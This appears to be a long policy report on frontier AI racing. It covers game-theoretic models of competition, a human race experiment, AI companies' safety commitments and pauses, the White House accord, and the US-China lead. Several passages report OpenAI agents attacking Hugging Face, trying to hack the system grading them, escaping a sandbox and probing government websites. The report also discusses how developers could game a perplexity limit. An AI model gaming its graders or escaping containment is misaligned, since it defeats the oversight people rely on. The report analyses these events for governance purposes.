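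Companies learn how close the race is from published test scores, and they could learn from inspections whether a rival has kept a promise. An evaluator could confirm that each company had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing how close its unreleased models were to a competitor's. That would support restraint and give a leading company worried about its position less reason to cut corners on safety.

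### The prize and the shared danger

A company may race because it wants to win, or because much of the harm it risks would fall on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to separate these two reasons. The second is the hazard externality, the danger that one developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores.

In Gan's baseline, three equal companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, who arrive together, wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

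A company that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and about 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. The delay also reduces danger for the whole industry, but the company counts only its own third of that benefit. It will therefore accept the delay only if the full benefit is at least three times its 2.75 percent loss, or about 8.3 percent. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the takeoff period.

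If a common rule limits all three competing developers at once, they slow down together. Their odds of winning don't change, and they count the whole reduction in danger. Together they would accept a month's delay for a benefit of 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of what a racing company requires.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
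|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing only the prize for speed would close 63 of them, while making companies count all the danger they create would close 42 with the contest still in place. The two causes reinforce each other, so each appears to account for more of the difference if it is removed first. Gan averages the results from both orders and attributes 65 percent of the difference to the contest.

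That share depends on how dangerous AI is. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The common rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 3.8 percent.

### One company's restraint, more safety research and full openness

If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. If the company cuts its research only to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent.

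Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that commits itself to caution, because rivals in their model respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, when one company slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large compared with what each company is worth without it, but they speed up if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals there don't respond to a small slowdown. Without better estimates of what winning is worth, these models can't show whether one careful company could slow a race.

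Gan also tests requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. Racing companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow companies, since it covers safety controls but sets no limit on speed.

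This result seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress encourages restraint. Gan's model has no threshold below which development is perfectly safe. Better safety research lowers the remaining danger, so another month of delay helps less, and companies use some of the improvement to go faster. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent.

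Even so, companies offset only about a quarter of the improvement in that case. Neither model supports the claim that safety research is self-defeating because it encourages racing. The models differ on whether it slows companies down, which probably depends on whether safety research can identify a level of capability that companies can trust to be safe.

Complete openness does as well as the common rule. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Each company's research would also bring the same danger to everyone's models, including its own, which would remove the hazard externality. In the baseline, the companies would then choose the same 0.06 percent of computing power for research.

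No developer publishes all its findings immediately. A company that waits six months to publish gets a six-month head start, and keeping research private restores the competition. Gan also doesn't account for the fact that published findings would reach foreign rivals. Catastrophe in the model means AI escaping control, so the model also excludes people who might use openly published capabilities to build a weapon.

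### How much depends on assumed inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to Gan's model, so they aren't evidence that racing is dangerous. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that the model would produce that share. The model's contribution is an estimate of how much slower the same companies would go under other arrangements.

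Some changes to the inputs make little difference. For example, if the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule extends it to 84 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. But the calculation has no solution if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because companies would not choose 50 percent research at any value for the strength of the contest.

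The most important assumption is that delay makes AI safer by giving safety researchers more time. In the baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing, a delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

Adding companies also increases the risk in Gan's model. With two companies, research takes 11 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, those figures rise to 95 percent and 81 percent. This fits the earlier finding about larger fields, but only if each added company makes the others race harder. If Gan instead assigns a fixed amount of danger to every company's models, individual companies may slow down as more join, although the total danger still rises in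 the cases tested.

A common rule of 0.06 percent would leave about one chip in 1,700 for capability research, nearly a complete stop. This rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, but the public might want a different one. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models, which would favor going faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies, which would favor going even slower. Each company in the model also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival that breaks a promise.

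### An experiment with human players

In models, companies calculate the best response to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines what people do, using the decisions of 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Each player acted as a company competing against one other person.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more that round. Against a Safe opponent it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

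Choosing Unsafe also put a player's own earnings at risk. Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20 percent risk.

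Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others.

The payoffs may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If two players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. A player who chose Unsafe just once, against an opponent who always stayed Safe, would win the whole prize with only a small risk of a setback. That player's expected payoff would be about 103 points in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group, so a single Unsafe move was very tempting in both.

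The researchers also looked for other patterns and found that people tended to follow their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position. This resembles the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company races if it expects its rival to race. People who began with an Unsafe move were also more likely to choose Unsafe later.

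The effect in the title, that falling behind leads people to take risks, has weaker support. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The effect largely disappeared when a player had just chosen Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

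Fernández Domingos and Han noticed these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the results shouldn't be read as cause and effect. The evidence that people copy an opponent's risk-taking is reasonably good. The evidence about falling behind is suggestive, and another experiment should test it by randomly assigning some players a disadvantage.

Language models are not an easy substitute for people in that experiment. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven models played the same game and did not share a common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and describing the game differently could change their moves.

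### From games to companies

These games show that a company can race while sincerely fearing the result. Racing is therefore weaker evidence that a company's warnings are insincere, since a frightened company and an indifferent one might develop AI at the same speed. A frightened company also has an honest reason to ask for regulation. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". But a company that wanted rules for selfish reasons could use the same argument, and the games provide no way to distinguish the two.

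These models are also not evidence that AI is dangerous, because the level of danger is one of their inputs. Someone who thinks the danger is low can accept all of Fudenberg and Koh's mathematics and still conclude that companies should race.

The experiment leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a real catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. In that respect, its players had more reason to be careful than companies do. But an executive who believes that a mistake could kill everyone has far more to lose than a few points in an online game.

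Companies also depend on investors and customers in ways that most of these models leave out. Gan, for instance, takes the growth of each company's stock of chips as given, so restraint may hurt a company more than it does in the model. But real companies can sign contracts, share an inspector and lobby for a law that binds them all, which players in a simple game can't do.

The best test of the theory would be whether one developer slows down after a rival visibly does. Outsiders can rarely check this, because training schedules are mostly secret and a model may come out late for many reasons other than restraint.

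## Do safety commitments hold when rivals press ahead?

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Training schedules are mostly secret, but outsiders can compare these policies with what the companies later did. The companies have since either weakened the promises that would have slowed them most or made those promises conditional on what rivals do. Yet in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training when no law required it.

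### Promises with exceptions

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, that December.

Anthropic and OpenAI both later added exceptions. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce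 the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's reason was that its contribution to the danger would be small in such a situation. That is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one model that gives expert advice on pathogens. Once an unprotected model is available, a second adds little. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's AI could escape separately. Suppose every developer with weak safeguards has an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a model. If one developer has weak safeguards and four others relax theirs to match, each of the four adds less than two percentage points to the chance that at least one developer loses control that year, but together they raise it from 2 percent to 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵).

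In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. As TIME described the new policy, Anthropic would at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. These conditions wouldn't require a delay if Anthropic were only level with its rivals, even if the risk were significant.

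Anthropic defended this position again in June, when neither it nor OpenAI was offering to slow down first. It conceded that one company could pause more easily than many, but argued that this would mostly let whoever kept going take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and wanted democratic governments to set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

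Anthropic's new policy dropped the promise to pause and relied more on disclosure, including regular risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

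Five days later, in an amended share-sale filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Disclosure helped here, since an outsider with access to internal data could correct the company's account. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Competition can therefore weaken promises of openness as well as promises to pause.

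### Testing time, dissolved teams and departures

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

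Testing time seems to have shrunk too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation is surely part of the explanation, since a program can run thousands of standard questions overnight. But it is a weaker answer to the tester's point, because standard questions can only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

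A New York Times investigation in September 2026 reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

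Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

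Resignations are a biased sample because contented employees stay and say little. Coxon's account is more useful than most because he did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. He complained that sincere people still give way under competitive pressure, as the models of racing also predict.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

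*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had responded by pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety. Some training must have restarted within six weeks, because OpenAI announced a second pause in late September. Its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The security upgrades made after the first attack had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). This time the agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

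These pauses are evidence of restraint, because training computers are expensive to leave idle or move to other work, and OpenAI stopped twice without assurance that its rivals would stop too. OpenAI representatives told reporters they had discussed pausing with Anthropic, Google and other companies, according to ABC News.

But the pauses are weaker evidence that a company will slow down because of a danger that hasn't materialized. OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, and it had ordinary business reasons to fix the fault before its agents broke into something more important. The second pause also shows that the first was too short or that OpenAI made the wrong repairs during it.

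A pause in training does not necessarily delay products either. Three days after Kahn's report, OpenAI presented many new products, including a personal assistant, at its annual developer event. It released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. A company can keep selling and improving models it has already trained, so customers may hardly notice a pause of a few weeks.

Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". This restraint would have cost the company more if it had gone without the money, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

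### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning for the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and proposed three steps:

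1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
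3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify that both sides were complying.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and called on governments to require the same of other companies. This step places little burden on a developer, because giving an evaluator access to its offices and systems doesn't slow research. It is still worth having, because the other steps depend on companies being able to prove they have kept their word.

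Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator whom Anthropic has invited in has no such backing. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

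The objection about penalties is right, but evaluators can achieve something without them. METR's November findings publicly contradicted the company's own risk report just before its shares went on sale. An evaluator can embarrass a company that cares about its reputation, but it can do nothing beyond publishing more reports if the company decides that winning is worth the embarrassment.

### The White House accord

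On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarizes as a company's own controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

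The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties for breaking it, and places no limit on how fast companies may advance, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord's main achievement was to spread the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had shown less interest in it. That could make it easier for Congress to require the practice later, since all the leading developers would already have accepted it. But the accord does little about racing. A company could pass every audit while advancing as fast as its chips allowed, and it would have no assurance that its rivals were holding back.

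### What Anthropic told investors

In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October registration statement, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but considered the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry took part. He also found that its business plan centered on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

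These passages deserve more weight than an essay, because a company faces legal liability for misleading investors. They also show how directly the commitment to safety conflicts with the business plan. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing role in building its successors was one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down, but in October his company described the same process as necessary for its survival.

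Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford a delay of a few weeks. But it had also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and it will need very fast growth to pay for that.

Ordinary shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. According to its filing, the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic's trust can choose most of the directors. If Anthropic breaks a safety promise, its leaders will therefore find it harder to blame impatient investors than rivals.

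### The steps of November 30

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic took several further steps without waiting for anyone else. Amodei (2026) announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei described the steps as experiments and did not make them permanent commitments.

| Step | What Anthropic is holding back | What continues |
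|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model, for its first 14 days, in research on more capable models | Safety and security work with that model |
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January | Other capability research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Sales of existing models |

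Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic is using the delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If that is accurate, the delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because no accident forced it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

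Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these steps would slow Anthropic down. The six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research goes on, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, so it would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. In that case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

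These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that would like companies to slow down much more. But whether or not the model is right, a company that delays one training run can make up most of the lost time, because it keeps its researchers, chips and other experiments. The slowdown in capabilities is therefore much shorter than six weeks, which could otherwise matter in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

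Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that morning. This is only weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which might have attracted buyers, and the shares had recently fallen below their offer price. Still, investors clearly didn't treat a short delay as a disaster.

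Amodei also wanted the law to go much further than Anthropic had gone alone. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block the training or the internal use, and it would license any private organizations that did the testing.

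The proposal differed greatly from the bill Anthropic had circulated in October, which would have let evaluators certify themselves and overridden state laws. Amodei now argued that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to be stricter. Anthropic had faced six weeks of fierce criticism by then, so it may have acted as much from public pressure as from principle. The proposal fits the company's consistent position that it will do a little on its own but much more under a rule that applies to every developer.

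Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and he made one broader promise, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot verify, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to published thresholds that outsiders could check.

### OpenAI's proposal for moving limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan on the same day. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

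A limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where:

- N is the number of tokens in the test text.
- pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i.
- Σ adds up the logarithms for all N tokens.

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 25 percent, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At 50 percent, its perplexity is 2. The measure has advantages for an agreement between rivals because it takes little compute to calculate, it improves gradually as models get better, and developers can check it during pretraining, before the model can do anything dangerous.

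In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan raised three objections to a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks such as fixing a program. It can make the model far better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at its perplexity limit would have a strong reason to use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead.

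A developer could also easily game the test by training a model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other skills intact. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results, because models divide text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 4 can mean different things for different models. An independent tester could make results comparable by measuring prediction per character on secret text, but that wouldn't solve the problem with reinforcement learning.

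Kaplan's objections look decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but perplexity could still be one measure among several. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. A rival answering with data within five days is a modest sign that the two companies want an agreement.

Both companies' plans also require someone to decide whether safeguards are adequate, which Lifland considers a serious weakness. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, because a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge a safety argument.

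### Does good practice spread?

Amodei's main justification for building dangerous technology is what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that if a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible, competition for staff, customers and good publicity will lead other companies to copy them. His clearest example is from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

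This mechanism is believable because researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. However, the claim comes from the person whose strategy depends on it, who names no companies or practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whatever their real reasons for joining, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to candidates. Copying the practices would be just as useful, but rivals could stop once they realized their mistake.

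Published safety policies are the best-known case of apparent copying. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 16 frontier developers had committed to having one, and Anthropic noted that its own was the first. This order of events fits Amodei's claim, but governments had also asked for such policies. The British government requested them before its 2023 summit, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic probably helped by showing what a policy could look like, and governments gave the other companies a reason to write one.

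The evidence that one company's commitment prompted another's is stronger for embedded evaluators. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" (quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*). Companies rarely acknowledge that they are copying a rival's promise. OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and badly needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack, so it might have invited evaluators in anyway. But Amodei's announcement seems to have determined at least the timing and form of OpenAI's promise. Two and a half weeks later, the White House accord called for outside evaluators across the industry.

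In both cases, companies readily copied measures that didn't slow them down, such as publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator. They have been much slower to copy anything that would make them fall behind their rivals, and Anthropic itself gave up the most demanding part of its original policy. Companies may also copy each other's weaker commitments. Anthropic's clause about lowering safeguards came six months before OpenAI's, though OpenAI could easily have thought of the same exception independently.

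Anthropic's training delay is a better test, because Anthropic at least gives something up by delaying. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run in the coming months and cites Anthropic's example as the reason, Amodei's claim will be much stronger. OpenAI partly influenced Anthropic's decision, though more through its accident than through its restraint.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top also has a drawback, because the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and that its "top" is still far too low. In Gan's model, a fourth racing company adds six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so a careful newcomer would reduce the overall risk only if it improved its rivals' conduct enough to offset more than that.

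## Would slower American development hand the lead to China?

A common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026, President Trump called the danger a hoax designed to help China. Ten days later, while Xi Jinping was visiting the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails.

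People who fear an AI catastrophe also make this argument. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants a slower pace, coordination with China and continued export controls.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. The American lead is short.
3. Losing the lead would be dangerous, and perhaps irreversible.
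4. Catastrophic risk work causes enough delay to matter.

Someone could accept everything about China and still have no reason to object to a safety test that takes an afternoon.

### How long is the lead?

Most estimates of the American lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cyber capability as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

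In July, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separately estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

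The gap between open and closed models is only a proxy for the gap between the countries. Companies in both countries may have better models than they release. Release dates can understate the American lead when an American company withholds its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and overstate it when a Chinese company does the same.

Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. As AI does more of the research, a developer with ten times the chips can run far more AI researchers than a rival with an equally good model. A lack of money limits how fast Chinese companies can close that gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

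Months are an awkward unit for measuring the gap. A four-month gap means that the follower is where the leader was four months ago, but the follower may need more or less than four months to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the leaders sped up to four points a month and the follower stayed eight points behind, the gap would fall to two months even though the follower was no closer in capability.

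### Chips, rented computers and copied answers

The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a license. Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

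Bessent has an interest in saying that the controls work. But if he is even roughly right, it is odd that Chinese models are only months behind. Efficient research probably explains part of this. Chinese companies have also had two ways around the chip shortage.

One option for Chinese developers is to rent computing power in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the gap measured in October could soon grow.

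The other is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In April, the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the accusation appeared to rest on American companies' suspicions that Chinese users had collected answers through thousands of fake accounts. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of China's progress comes from copying. That share matters a great deal for what an American slowdown would do, because Chinese developers can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

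### What a delay does to the lead

Suppose the United States leads by L months and delays its own progress by D months. The lead afterwards is

L − (1 − c)D + R

where:

- c is the share of the American delay that passes on to the follower. It is 1 if the follower copies everything and 0 if it builds independently.
- R is the number of months by which the follower decides to slow down.

The table starts from a six-month lead. The delays come from estimates in earlier sections, and the last column assumes an independent follower slows by as much as the leader.

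| American delay | Follower copies | Half the delay passes on | Follower builds independently | Follower also slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Anthropic's six-week training delay) | 6.0 months | 5.95 months | 5.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 16 days (dedicated safety research in Gan's baseline) | 6.0 months | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 months (Amodei's proposed waiting period) | 6.0 months | 5.0 months | 4.0 months | 6.0 months |
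| 12 months (Gan's common rule with a capped delay) | 6.0 months | 0 months | 6 months behind | 6.0 months |

Ordinary safety research barely affects the lead, even against a fully independent rival, so it wouldn't hand the lead to China unless the two countries were within weeks of each other. The concern is serious for a year's slowdown that binds every American company, because China would take the lead if it developed AI independently and didn't slow down.

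The first two delays are also estimates for one company, and the country loses less time than the company does. If the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next one, it could stop for a year and the American lead would shrink by only two months.

Some risk work lengthens the lead, such as Fable 5's filters against copying and Anthropic's efforts to make its models harder to steal. If these measures succeed, they raise L but also lower c, because they force the follower to build independently. Each month of a later American slowdown then shortens the lead by more.

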